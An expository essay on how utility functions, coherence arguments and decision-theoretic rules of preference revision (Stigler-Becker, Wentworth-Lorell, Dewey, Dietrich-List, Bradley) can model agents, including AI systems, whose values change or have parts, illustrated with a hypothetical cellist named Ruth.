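# Utility-Function Models of Agents with Changing and Compositional Values

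## What a utility function says about an agent

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to reason about how capable machines would behave. In the standard model, an agent's beliefs change with the evidence, but its single utility function stays the same. People do not obviously fit this model. They come to want new things for their own sake and stop wanting old ones, and much of what they want has parts they can revise. AI systems that acquire their behaviour through training may resemble people in both respects.

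Ruth, a hypothetical woman, plays the cello at twenty for its own sake. She would play without an audience or pay. At forty she no longer plays. She spends her weekends restoring a wetland outside her village, also for its own sake, and mostly can't remember what she found so absorbing about practicing the cello. She didn't change because she discovered something about music or wetlands. What could we learn about Ruth from a single utility function?

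### Preferences, axioms and numbers

Utility functions start from preferences. Ruth strictly prefers A to B if she wants A more, is indifferent if she wants them equally, and weakly prefers A if she wants it at least as much. Many economists have taken "Ruth prefers A to B" to mean only that she never chooses B when A is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement, which explains the choice. On the behavioural reading, Ruth's change of preference is the same thing as her change of habits, so it cannot explain why she put the cello away.

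In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences can be represented by numbers. They considered lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A modern statement of their theorem uses four axioms. Completeness holds if, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity holds if an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. Continuity applies when an agent prefers A to B and B to C. The agent must then prefer a gamble between A and C over B if the chance of A is high enough, and prefer B over the gamble if the chance of C is high enough. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse any risk of it, however small. Independence holds if an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% brings the same thing either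 way. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains the idea behind independence, which is that an outcome that does not depend on the choice should not affect the choice.

People dispute all four axioms. Completeness looks especially doubtful, since hardly anyone has a settled preference between every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists answer that rationality requires only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent with circular preferences poorer.

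If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, then by the representation theorem there is a function U such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. A lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose Ruth, at twenty, is deciding whether to audition for a conservatory, which would take months of tedious preparation. She assigns a utility of 100 to winning a place, −20 to preparing and failing, and 0 to staying at home. She thinks she has a one-in-four chance of getting in. Auditioning therefore has an expected utility of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−20) = 10, which is higher than the 0 for staying at home, so she auditions.

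The numbers represent the odds at which Ruth would change her mind. She breaks even when the outcome valued at 100 has a one in six chance, since 1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × (−20) = 0. Once the ends of the scale are set at 100 and −20, the 0 for staying at home means only that she breaks even at those odds. Adding the same constant to all three numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any of her choices.

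This freedom makes a change of values awkward to describe. If Ruth's love of music fades until a place is worth only 40, her break-even chance rises to one in three, and she stays at home. Multiplying the new numbers by 2.5 gives 100, −50 and 0, which suggest that she loves music as much as ever but has come to hate wasted effort. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences. A utility function represents how an agent trades off outcomes at one time, but it gives no common scale for comparing how much Ruth cared before with how much she cares now.

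The theorem also makes "maximise your expected utility" odd advice, because an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already ranks options by expected utility, and one whose preferences violate them has no such function to maximise. The theorem does provide a compact description of preferences. Describing an agent's ranking of 100 outcomes pair by pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and there are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, 100 numbers determine its ranking of all the outcomes and lotteries.

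### Savage's table and Jeffrey's propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses lotteries with known probabilities. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay about applying utility functions to AI, objects that the theorem therefore cannot explain why an agent would have probabilities at all. Another replies that known probabilities can be used to measure an agent's own. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a 60% chance of A (with B otherwise) and a deal that yields A if the jury likes Baroque music and B if it doesn't. Then she is treating it as 60% likely that the jury likes Baroque music.

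In 1954, Leonard Savage went further and derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He separated acts (auditioning), states of the world (the jury's taste) and consequences (a place, or wasted months). He assigned utilities to consequences, and preferences between acts follow from those utilities and the probabilities of the states. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory replaces all three categories with propositions. A single desirability function gives each proposition a number for how welcome the news of its truth would be. Jeffrey's theory can therefore represent Ruth's hope that the jury likes Baroque music, which Savage's framework cannot do because the hope is a preference about a state.

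The choice of framework affects how a change of preference can be represented. Suppose Ruth decides against the audition. In Savage's terms, her estimate of her chances may have dropped to one in ten, which makes the expected utility 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8. Or her chances may be unchanged but a place now worth only 40 to her, which makes it −5. A neighbour who sees only that she stays at home cannot tell which happened, but Savage's theory distinguishes a change in probabilities from a change in the utilities of consequences. Jeffrey's desirabilities shift in both cases, so his followers need a further way to separate new information from new values, as well as rules of conditioning for updating desirabilities.

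### Derived and fundamental preferences

Ruth's two reasons for staying at home illustrate the distinction between derived and fundamental preferences, which does not depend on Savage. A derived preference follows from an agent's other preferences together with beliefs. If Ruth favours one conservatory because she thinks a certain teacher works there, she loses that preference when she hears that the teacher has left, though her deeper preferences have not changed. A fundamental preference is not grounded in or justified by the agent's other preferences and beliefs. Terminal values, the things an agent wants for their own sake, give rise to preferences of this kind. At twenty, Ruth had a fundamental preference for an evening with the cello over an evening without it.

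A fundamental preference can change in response to information. Suppose a sociable man learns from a letter that someone he loved has died, and afterwards he no longer enjoys company. The letter caused the change but gave him no reason to think worse of parties, so the change in his preference was fundamental. With real people, it can be hard to tell whether news justifies a change in preference or only causes it.

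An observer also cannot tell which preferences are fundamental from their content. Suppose two people both want to do good and to obey God, and both believe that God commands the good. One wants to do good because she wants to obey God, while the other wants to obey God because he wants to do good, so their fundamental preferences differ. Some preferences seem to be both fundamental and derived. A citizen, for example, may want democracy for its own sake and also because she expects it to reduce corruption.

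A preference can be fundamental and still depend on circumstances. Ruth would stop loving the cello if she learned that each note she played hurt somebody, but this does not show that she derived her love of it from some further preference. If every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on forever or loop back on itself. A finite brain cannot store an endless chain, and on the usual view of justification, preferences that justify one another in a circle are not justified at all. Most people, if pressed for reasons, eventually say that they just like something.

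### A function that fits any life

A single utility function can be made to fit a person's whole life. Its outcomes are entire histories of the world, and it assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all the others. If Ruth takes up the cello at twenty and gives it up at forty, both choices are steps toward the history worth 1, so on this account her values never changed. If she had become a dentist instead, a function that assigned 1 to that history would have fit equally well.

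The construction also works under chance and uncertainty. Let π be Ruth's policy, a rule that specifies what she does after every possible course of events. Define U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π specifies at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. If Ruth follows π, her utility is 1 however events turn out, so her expected utility is 1. Any policy with some chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility.

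AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* attributes a version of this argument to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who built on earlier observations, and illustrates it with a creature that only twitches, which also maximises expected utility for a suitable utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence rules out no behaviour, and so does not logically imply that an agent has goals in any ordinary sense. Someone who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple seems to violate transitivity, but even these trades are coherent if an apple on Monday and an apple on Thursday count as different outcomes.

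The natural remedy is to admit only reasonable utility functions, but it is hard to say which ones are reasonable. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers several restrictions and finds fault with each. Limiting complexity would exclude human values, which are complicated. Allowing only functions of the world's present state would also exclude them, because people care about the past and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that humans be able to understand the function seems to exclude an AI that had extrapolated the values of an octopus.

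The same essay separates four claims that people conflate when they argue about whether an agent "has" a utility function. One is that the first human-level AI will behave as if it maximised some utility function, and another is that far more capable systems will do so more and more closely. The third is that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences. The fourth is that a person's values would converge on some utility function, given enough time and resources for reflection. The whole-history construction makes the first two claims true however the machines behave, so they have no content unless the allowed functions are restricted. It doesn't support the other two, because fitting a function to someone's behaviour doesn't show that the function is a useful model or that their values would converge on it.

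### What to ask of a formalism

Since some function always exists, the interesting question is how a given function helps the person who writes it down. A better function for Ruth gives her one point for each year of cello before she turns thirty and one point for each year of wetland work after that. It is short and fits both halves of her life. But because cello years after thirty count for nothing, it implies that at twenty she should be willing to sign away her cello from her thirtieth birthday onward for a small sum. A twenty-year-old who loves the cello would probably refuse, so the function fits the course of Ruth's life but misrepresents what she wanted at the time.

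This comparison gives three tests for a formalism. The first is whether it can represent the change in fewer terms than a record of the behaviour would need. The second is whether it makes predictions that some possible conduct would contradict. The third is whether Ruth, or a machine acting on her behalf, could use it to decide what to do.

The whole-history function fails all three. If Ruth makes one yes-or-no decision a day for twenty years, whoever writes the function down must list about 7,300 answers, which is just a record of her decisions. It predicts nothing, because nobody can fill it in until she has acted. As guidance, it amounts to "do whatever you are going to do". The dated function is compact and makes a prediction, though a doubtful one.

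A theory can predict people's choices well without being a good guide to how they should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide from its use in classical economics as a theory of how they do. Prospect theory, which behavioural economists built to fit the choices people actually make under risk, predicts experimental results better. But as another commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* points out, there are no arguments like those for expected utility for adopting prospect theory as a standard for one's own values. Compactness and prediction, by contrast, can support each other. Someone who expects capable agents to look like utility maximisers may be betting that simple goals plus a simple picture of the world will predict what such agents do in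 unfamiliar situations better than a list of their habits would. Because that bet could turn out wrong, it is more informative than the bare claim that some utility function exists.

Ruth's case raises two difficulties for a formalism meant to pass these tests. The first is that her preferences change over time. Different utility functions represent her preferences at twenty and at forty, and the axioms constrain her preferences at each age separately. They include no rule for getting from the earlier function to the later one, or for deciding which of the two should count when she makes a decision at twenty that will bind her at forty.

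Utility functions are also poorly suited to compositional goals, which depend on how parts fit together. Richard Ngo's 2026 essay *On Goal-Models* describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because the central examples, such as a function of the goods someone consumes, score every possible world by a few simple features. Ngo contrasts this with the goal of creating a great cathedral. The architect has an ideal that includes how the parts fit together, and may have no meaningful score for how far another cathedral falls short of it. Ngo proposes to describe such goals with goal-models, which are structured representations of how an agent wants the world to be, but calls the idea inchoate.

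Ruth's goal for the wetland has parts in this sense. It involves native plants, a natural water level and the idea of restoring something to how it was. Suppose an ecologist tells her that the site was dry meadow until a miller dammed the stream two centuries ago. This undermines the concept of restoration she used to state her goal. She might now want the meadow, or keep the marsh and stop calling it restoration, or decide that she cared about the herons all along. A list of outcomes with numbers beside them does not show the parts of her goal, so it cannot help her revise the goal when one part no longer makes sense.

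## Explaining value change as learning about fixed values

Someone who thinks that terminal values never change could say that Ruth has wanted the same thing all her life, perhaps to be absorbed in skilled work that makes something beautiful. At twenty she got most of it from the cello, and at forty she gets most of it from the wetland. On this view, only her skills, circumstances and knowledge of herself have changed. Unlike the whole-history function, this account could turn out to be wrong, because it predicts that if the marsh dried up, Ruth would look for another absorbing craft and not settle for watching television.

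### Fixed tastes and changing prices

In a classic defence of fixed tastes, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. They admit that nobody can prove this directly, and defend the assumption by its usefulness for research. Economists who assume fixed tastes have to explain a change in behaviour by looking for changes in prices and incomes, instead of ending the explanation at a change in taste.

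In their theory, people get utility from "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, rather than directly from what they buy. They produce these commodities using purchases, time and skill, and a fixed function U(Z₁, …, Zₘ) gives the utility of the amounts they produce. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the person's cost of producing one more unit. A change in shadow prices can therefore change what people buy and do while U stays the same.

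The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the man becomes a more skilled listener, which makes appreciation cheaper for him. Suppose an hour of his time is worth $20. As a beginner, he gets two units of appreciation from an hour of listening, at $10 each. Years later he gets four, at $5 each, so he consumes more of them. Whether he also spends more time on music depends on how strongly he responds to the lower price. If his consumption rises from 10 units to 20, he still listens for five hours, but if it rises to 30, he listens for seven and a half.

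In Stigler and Becker's account, people use heroin to produce euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria more expensive because it takes more heroin to produce. Suppose a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 after a year. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his taste for euphoria has not changed. Stigler and Becker argue that heroin use grows with exposure because the demand for euphoria was insensitive to price to begin with, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes users insensitive to price. They predict that a tax will reduce consumption only a little when a good is harmfully addictive, like heroin, and a lot when it is beneficially addictive, like music.

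They explain fashion by a constant taste for social distinction. People gain distinction by spotting early what others will later approve of. This lowers the standing of everyone else, who must then buy the new style to keep up. This would explain why fashions are strong in clothes, which are visible and don't last long, weaker in houses, and absent in car pistons.

The theory explains Ruth's case less well. Stigler and Becker expect musical skill to decline late in life, when few years remain in which to benefit from practice, but Ruth had decades left when she stopped. They would have to find some other change, such as a better-paid job that made her practice time more expensive. They also don't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Heroin raises a further problem because it acts directly on the brain. If preferences are judgements that a brain makes,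 a drug could alter them whether or not shadow prices change, and a model's fit to the user's purchases is no reason to rule this out.

### Reward as evidence about one's values

In Stigler and Becker's model, consumers know their own tastes. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, think that people mostly don't. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they point to how people talk about their values. One person says she tried something she thought she wanted and found it dull. Another says a goal he pursued for years was a social script and never really his. Both speak as if they had corrected a mistaken belief about their values.

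If people learn about their values, they need evidence, but facts about the outside world do not settle what anyone should want. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence is reward, meaning the brain's signals of enjoyment or disgust. On their view, reward is evidence of what a person values, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, but it is not itself what she values.

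Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. Suppose a diner starts with a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5 that she values escamoles. She thinks she would enjoy the first bite with probability 0.8 if she does value them and 0.3 if she doesn't. She enjoys it. By Bayes' rule her credence becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Then somebody tells her that escamoles are ant larvae, and she feels disgust. Suppose she thinks disgust has probability 0.2 if she values the dish and 0.6 if she doesn't. Her credence that she values it falls to about 0.47. But she then realises that she has an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth, which has nothing to do with her values. If that reflex alone would produce disgust half the time, then disgust has probability 0.6 if she values escamoles and 0.8 if she doesn't. Her disgust is now much weaker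 evidence, so her credence recovers to about 0.67. A second possible cause of a signal makes the signal less informative about the first, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

The diner can also learn about her values without feeling anything. If she already believes that she values health, and a friend convinces her that escamoles are healthy, she should think better of them straight away. Wentworth and Lorell can therefore treat beliefs about values like any other beliefs. If their view is right, people should discount a feeling once they know that something other than their values produced it.

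### Machines that learn a utility function

AI researchers have proposed building machines on the same plan. Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes an agent that does not know its utility function at the start. As LessWrong's *Value learning* recounts, he wanted an alternative to plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises specific rewards that can come apart from what people value. Dewey's agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), that gives each candidate U a probability after any history h of observations and actions. It chooses the action with the highest value of

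Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the first sum runs over possible future histories and the second over candidate utility functions. *Value learners & wireheading* points out what is distinctive here: the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign to the candidates if that future came about.

Suppose such a machine is buying Ruth a present and assigns probability 0.6 to a utility function on which she values music and 0.4 to one on which she values the marsh. Cello strings are worth 10 on the music function and 0 on the marsh function, and the reverse is true of waders. Buying strings at once has an expected utility of 6, and buying waders has 4. If asking Ruth lowers utility by 1 and she answers truthfully, asking first has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine asks.

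The machine's rule for learning stays fixed even if its opinion about what is valuable changes completely. The inner sum defines a single function of histories, V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), and the machine maximises the expected value of V throughout. Its designers have to choose the learning rule, and some rules would give an agent an incentive to influence which values it learns, a problem that Stuart Armstrong (2015) studies in *Motivated Value Selection*. They also have to put the candidate utility functions on a common scale. Tripling every number in the marsh function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but raises the expected utility of buying waders from 4 to 12, making it higher than that of the strings.

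A more recent proposal adds structure to the fixed values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that simple utility functions hide how people generate some of their values from other values they hold, and that a machine could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If a machine knew that Ruth cares about herons and believes they need marshes, it could predict that she would come to value a marsh she had never visited. This accounts well for new derived preferences, but it does not show that the basic values behind them stay the same.

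### Predictable drift

If a change of mind about one's values is really learning, it must obey the laws of probability, and one of these laws provides a test. Let V be the proposition that the diner values escamoles, and let e be any evidence she might receive. Her expected future credence in V is the sum of P(e) × P(V | e) over all possible e. Each term equals P(V and e), so the sum is P(V), her credence today. She can therefore expect her credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

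The escamoles example passes this test. Before the first bite, the probability that the diner will enjoy it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and enjoyment would raise her credence to 0.727. The probability that she won't enjoy it is 0.45, and her credence would then fall to 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.222. Her expected credence after the bite is therefore 0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5, the same as her credence before it.

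Suppose that Ruth, at twenty, is 90% sure that she values playing the cello for its own sake. She has watched older players give up, and expects that at forty she will be only 20% sure. If she expects learning to cause this drop, her two figures are inconsistent, and she should already be only 20% sure. If she remains 90% sure, she must expect something other than learning to lower her confidence, such as forgetting what playing was like or a change in her values. People about to have children are often in this position, since they foresee that they will care about different things but do not regard this as a reason to care about them now.

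The test concerns only Ruth's own predictions, because a teacher who knows more than she does may be able to foresee what she will learn. It applies to beliefs about values, not to behaviour, so Stigler and Becker's listener does not fail the test by predicting that he will consume more music appreciation as his skill grows. Passing the test does not show that a change was learning. If Ruth's love of music were equally likely to deepen or fade, her values themselves could change without any drift that she could have predicted.

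### Are the deeper values doing any work?

Wentworth and Lorell also mention a person who is now embarrassed by their teenage view of the highest purpose of human existence. They read that view as a mistaken belief about values, which the person has since corrected. Richard Kennaway replies that the teenager's values simply changed. The teenager surely learned things about the world too, but Kennaway sees no need for an unobservable deeper value that stayed the same throughout.

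The predictable-drift test doesn't settle this dispute. A teenager who knew how often people abandon such views should have been less confident in them. His confidence might mean that he judged the evidence about his fixed values poorly, or that he had different values then. A defender of fixed values can always choose the first interpretation, but each time she does, the fixed values explain a little less of what people do.

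The economist Robert Sugden raises a related objection in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*. He criticizes some economists' assumption that people have stable "latent" preferences which psychological factors distort. He argues that this assumption puts a rational agent inside each human being without psychological grounds, and that the latent preferences explain nothing.

Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, contains an answer. They imagine a television that shows many images of an invented object, the squirgle. The squirgle counts as a thing to the extent that treating the images as views of one object helps to predict or compress them. They think of values in the same way, with rewards in place of the images. It follows that a person's values have changed if two sets of values summarise her rewards better than one. Suppose it takes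 100 bits to write down a set of values, 10 bits to record the date of a change, and 5 bits to correct each wrongly predicted reward. If a single set of values gets 60 of Ruth's rewards wrong, it takes 400 bits in total. Two sets with a date between them and 10 errors take 260 bits, so her values changed. If the single set had made only 20 errors, it would have taken 200 bits, and it would be better to say that her values stayed the same.

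This is a reasonable reply to Kennaway, but it gives up the claim that values never change. Wentworth and Lorell cite ageing and pregnancy as cases where the body's reward signals shift over a long period and it makes sense to say that values change too. A commenter objects that this risks equating values with rewards. Rats normally dislike very salty water but enjoy it when they are short of salt, and it seems better to say that they value a stable salt balance all along. This fits the compression standard, because one rule about salt balance covers both conditions. It is much less clear that one rule covers a person before and after she has children, unless the rule is something like "she values having fun". A rule that broad would fit Ruth's cello and her wetland, but it would also have fitted dentistry.

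### The cost of calling every change information

Dietrich and List have looked most closely at whether every change of preference could be redescribed as learning. Their paper *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011) lists cases that seem to resist this. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A racist gets to know a neighbour of another race and gives up his racism. Drivers who always knew that SUVs burn a lot of fuel start to mind. The racist may well have learned something from his neighbour, but it is implausible that the businessman learned a fact from the crash that explains his new life.

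The theorist redescribes such cases by dividing outcomes more finely. An evening with the cello becomes a gamble between, say, an absorbing evening and a dull one. On this description, Ruth always preferred absorbing evenings and changed her habits because she revised her estimate of the odds. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, accept that this works for some changes but argue that it fails in general.

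One difficulty is that Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. At twenty, Ruth must have given some probability to every outcome that matters to her at forty, including ones she had never thought of. A defender could have her set aside some probability for "something I haven't imagined". But Ruth couldn't say how likely any particular experience would be if that were true, so she couldn't update that probability.

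Another difficulty is that people foresee changes in their preferences and guard against them. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would want wine. He doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there, so his preference fails the predictable-drift test. Wentworth and Lorell have a decent answer, since the man can attribute his craving to addiction and say that his values never changed. The answer is less convincing for the businessman, who endorses his new life and doesn't think of it as a craving.

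Dietrich and List add that learning rules out possibilities for good, so it cannot explain why people switch back and forth between preferences. This is too strong where evidence is noisy, since the diner's credence went up, down and up again, all by Bayes' rule. But someone who regularly wants one thing at work and another at home can predict each switch, so the switches are not learning. The theorist can still keep preferences fixed by treating wine at home and wine in a bar as different outcomes. If ten such yes-or-no circumstances matter, every original outcome splits into 1,024, and the agent needs beliefs and preferences about all of them. Dietrich and List find this psychologically implausible.

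Richard Bradley questions whether a fixed-taste theory is simpler than one in which tastes change. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), he suggests that the assumptions about belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Defenders can fairly reply that a change of taste can be used to explain any puzzling behaviour. Someone who explained fashion that way would probably have missed the role of social distinction. This is a good reason to look for a fixed-taste explanation first, though there may not be one.

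Dietrich and List think a different way of keeping preferences fixed is more promising. They distinguish the alternatives as an observer describes them from the alternatives as the agent perceives them, and hold preferences fixed only over the second. Someone who perceives a café latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them. If she later perceives them as different, she may prefer one, even though her underlying ranking hasn't changed. Similarly, Ruth might perceive an evening of practice as music at twenty and as hours of repetition at forty, while her ranking of perceived alternatives stays the same. But she need not have discovered any fact in between, so on this account the fixed ranking is no longer something she has been learning about.

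## Rules for revising preferences

Suppose that Ruth's fundamental preferences did change, and that some time in her thirties she came to prefer an evening without the cello to an evening with it. Many of her other preferences had depended on the old one, such as wanting a flat near the practice rooms and a job that left her evenings free. Philosophers have proposed rules for how the rest of a person's preferences should adjust after a change like this. Some rules operate on the numbers in Jeffrey's decision theory, and others on plain lists of preferences.

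### The desirability axiom

Jeffrey's desirability axiom connects an agent's desirabilities, v, with her probabilities, p. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

v(X or Y) = [v(X) × p(X) + v(Y) × p(Y)] / p(X or Y).

The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, and the likelier ways count for more.

In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) describes a dinner guest who would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. Suppose she values fish with white wine at 6, fish with red at 2, meat with red at −2 and meat with white at −6, and thinks the four combinations equally likely. By the axiom, v(fish) = (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and v(meat) = −4. White and red both average 0, so she doesn't yet mind which she brings.

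The four combinations together also average 0. This is the desirability of T, a proposition certain to be true, such as "they will serve fish or meat". Bradley favours setting v(T) at 0 because hearing T would be no news. A positive number then means good news and a negative number means bad news.

### Three kinds of conditioning

Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models, which differ in whether an agent's information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires can change. According to Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*, Bradley treats the desirabilities of possible worlds (complete ways for things to be) as fundamental because they and the probabilities determine the desirability of everything else. In the dinner example, the four combinations of food and wine can stand in for possible worlds. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that a brain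 can hold preferences over all possible worlds, and instead call a preference fundamental if it isn't based on any others.

In the classical model, only information changes. The agent becomes certain of some proposition A, and her new attitudes are the ones she already had on the supposition that A is true. Her new probabilities q and desirabilities w are

q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(X | A) = v(A and X) − v(A) + v(T).

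Subtracting v(A) removes the value of the news the guest has already received. If she learns that the hosts are serving fish, white wine becomes worth 6 − 4 + 0 = +2 and red becomes worth 2 − 4 + 0 = −2, so she takes the white.

Bradley supports the formula for desirabilities with a rough money-pump argument. Suppose the guest would pay 6 for fish and white wine together, but would sell the two separately for a total of 5. A dealer could repeatedly sell her the pair for 6 and buy the parts back for 5. To prevent this, the value of fish and the value of white wine given fish must add up to 6. The argument is rough because, as Bradley admits, nobody can easily buy and sell the truth of a proposition.

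The classical model applies only if learning A does not change the agent's conditional desirabilities, so that w(X | A) = v(X | A) for every X. Bradley calls this condition rigidity. A phone call to the hosts would normally satisfy it. Rigidity can fail when the way someone learns a fact has its own effect, as when a person discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. The letter that ended the sociable man's taste for parties also had such an effect.

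Now suppose the phone line is bad, and the guest is only 80% sure that she heard "fish". The Jeffrey model handles this by letting her prior beliefs change as well as her information, while her fundamental desires stay fixed. Her beliefs shift across a partition, which is a set of propositions A₁, A₂, … of which exactly one is true. Here they are "fish" and "meat". The formulas are

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

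w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k,

where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ) − v(T). The number k measures how much better the world looks than it did before. For the guest, k = 4 × 0.8 + (−4) × 0.2 = 2.4. If her choice of wine tells her nothing about the food, white is now worth 6 × 0.8 + (−6) × 0.2 − 2.4 = 1.2, and red is worth −1.2. All four combinations of food and wine have lost 2.4, so their order and the gaps between them are the same as before.

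A change of belief can still reverse a preference. Bradley imagines a man whose friend might invite him to lunch and would serve either pizza, which the man likes, or lasagne, which he strongly dislikes. Suppose that lunch with pizza is worth 4 to him, lunch with lasagne −8 and no invitation 2. He thinks he has an even chance of being invited and that each dish is equally likely if he goes. An invitation is then worth −2, so he hopes not to get one. But his wife reminds him that the friend made lasagne last time, which makes him certain that the friend would serve pizza. Now k = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so an invitation is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and no invitation is worth 2 − 3 = −1.

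The Jeffrey model requires both conditional beliefs and conditional desires to be rigid for every member of the partition. Rigidity can fail even when nobody is traumatised. Suppose Ruth thinks that anyone who takes the bus will probably be late, and then hears that a well-informed neighbour is taking it. She may conclude that the bus is running well today. Learning that he will take the bus has changed her belief about what will happen if he does. Because of failures like this, Bradley regards conditioning methods as tools of judgement rather than valid rules of inference in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005).

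Generalised conditioning allows information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all to change. Beliefs follow the same formula as in the Jeffrey model, and desirabilities become

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X).

The new element is w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ), the change in how much the agent wants each Aᵢ, whatever caused it. Rigidity now requires w(X | Aᵢ) = v(X | Aᵢ) for every X and every Aᵢ. Bradley's example is a woman who decides to get fit and comes to like the idea of a long walk to work. She wants the walk more than before, but she is still just as keen to phone her mother if she takes it. Given Jeffrey's axioms and some technical assumptions, Bradley proves that a change takes the generalised form exactly when the agent's preferences conditional on each Aᵢ stay the same.

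### A pure change of taste

Ruth's case is simplest if her tastes change while her beliefs do not. Till Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, shows that Bradley's formula then reduces to

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X).

Suppose Ruth plays the cello on half her evenings, and values an evening with the cello at 5 and one without it at −5. Her taste then changes, and the values become −1 and 1, so an evening with the cello has lost 6 points and one without it has gained 6. In a flat near the practice rooms she would play nine evenings in ten, so the flat's value to her falls from 4 to 4 − 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 = −0.8. In a cottage by the marsh she would play one evening in ten, so the cottage's value rises from −4 to −4 − 6 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.9 = 0.8. The value of a new bicycle, which wouldn't affect how often she plays, stays the same.

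This result is useful because it lets Ruth work out what to do about her housing from one change in taste and a few probabilities, without reconsidering everything she wants. The rule also implies that if the flat mattered to her only as a place to play, she should stop wanting it when she stops wanting to play.

The prediction depends on the choice of partition. If the partition contains only "cello" and "no cello", rigidity requires Ruth's preferences about how to spend a cello evening to stay the same. But she might lose interest in practising scales and want only to play easy duets with a friend. A finer partition, with separate entries for scales and duets, could accommodate this. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Bradley has shown that generalised conditioning on some partition can produce any change from one set of beliefs and desires to another. The model therefore makes predictions only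 when someone names the partition in advance. If the theorist may pick it afterwards, the model rules out nothing, much like the utility function that fits any life.

Holding Ruth's beliefs fixed is also artificial, because some of them are about what she will do. If she comes to dislike playing, she should expect to play less. Bradley notes that deciding an action would be desirable normally gives a person reason to think she will perform it, and says that no general rule determines how much. Ruth's beliefs can be adjusted afterwards, as a separate step. If she now expects to play one evening in ten, then k = −1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.8, so playing is worth −1.8 and not playing is worth 0.2, which leaves the gap between them at 2.

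This answers a puzzle that Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put to Jeffrey: how can an agent still have a reason to do something once she is certain that she will do it, if the news that she will do it is then worth 0, the same as T? Her reason is that the action is better than the alternative, and growing confidence does not shrink that difference.

### Keeping the change small

Bradley's formulas require a new desirability for every member of the partition, but a person often has much less information. Grüne-Yanoff describes a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling the Afghan and Chinese menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Adding this preference to the other two would create a cycle, so she has to decide which of them to give up.

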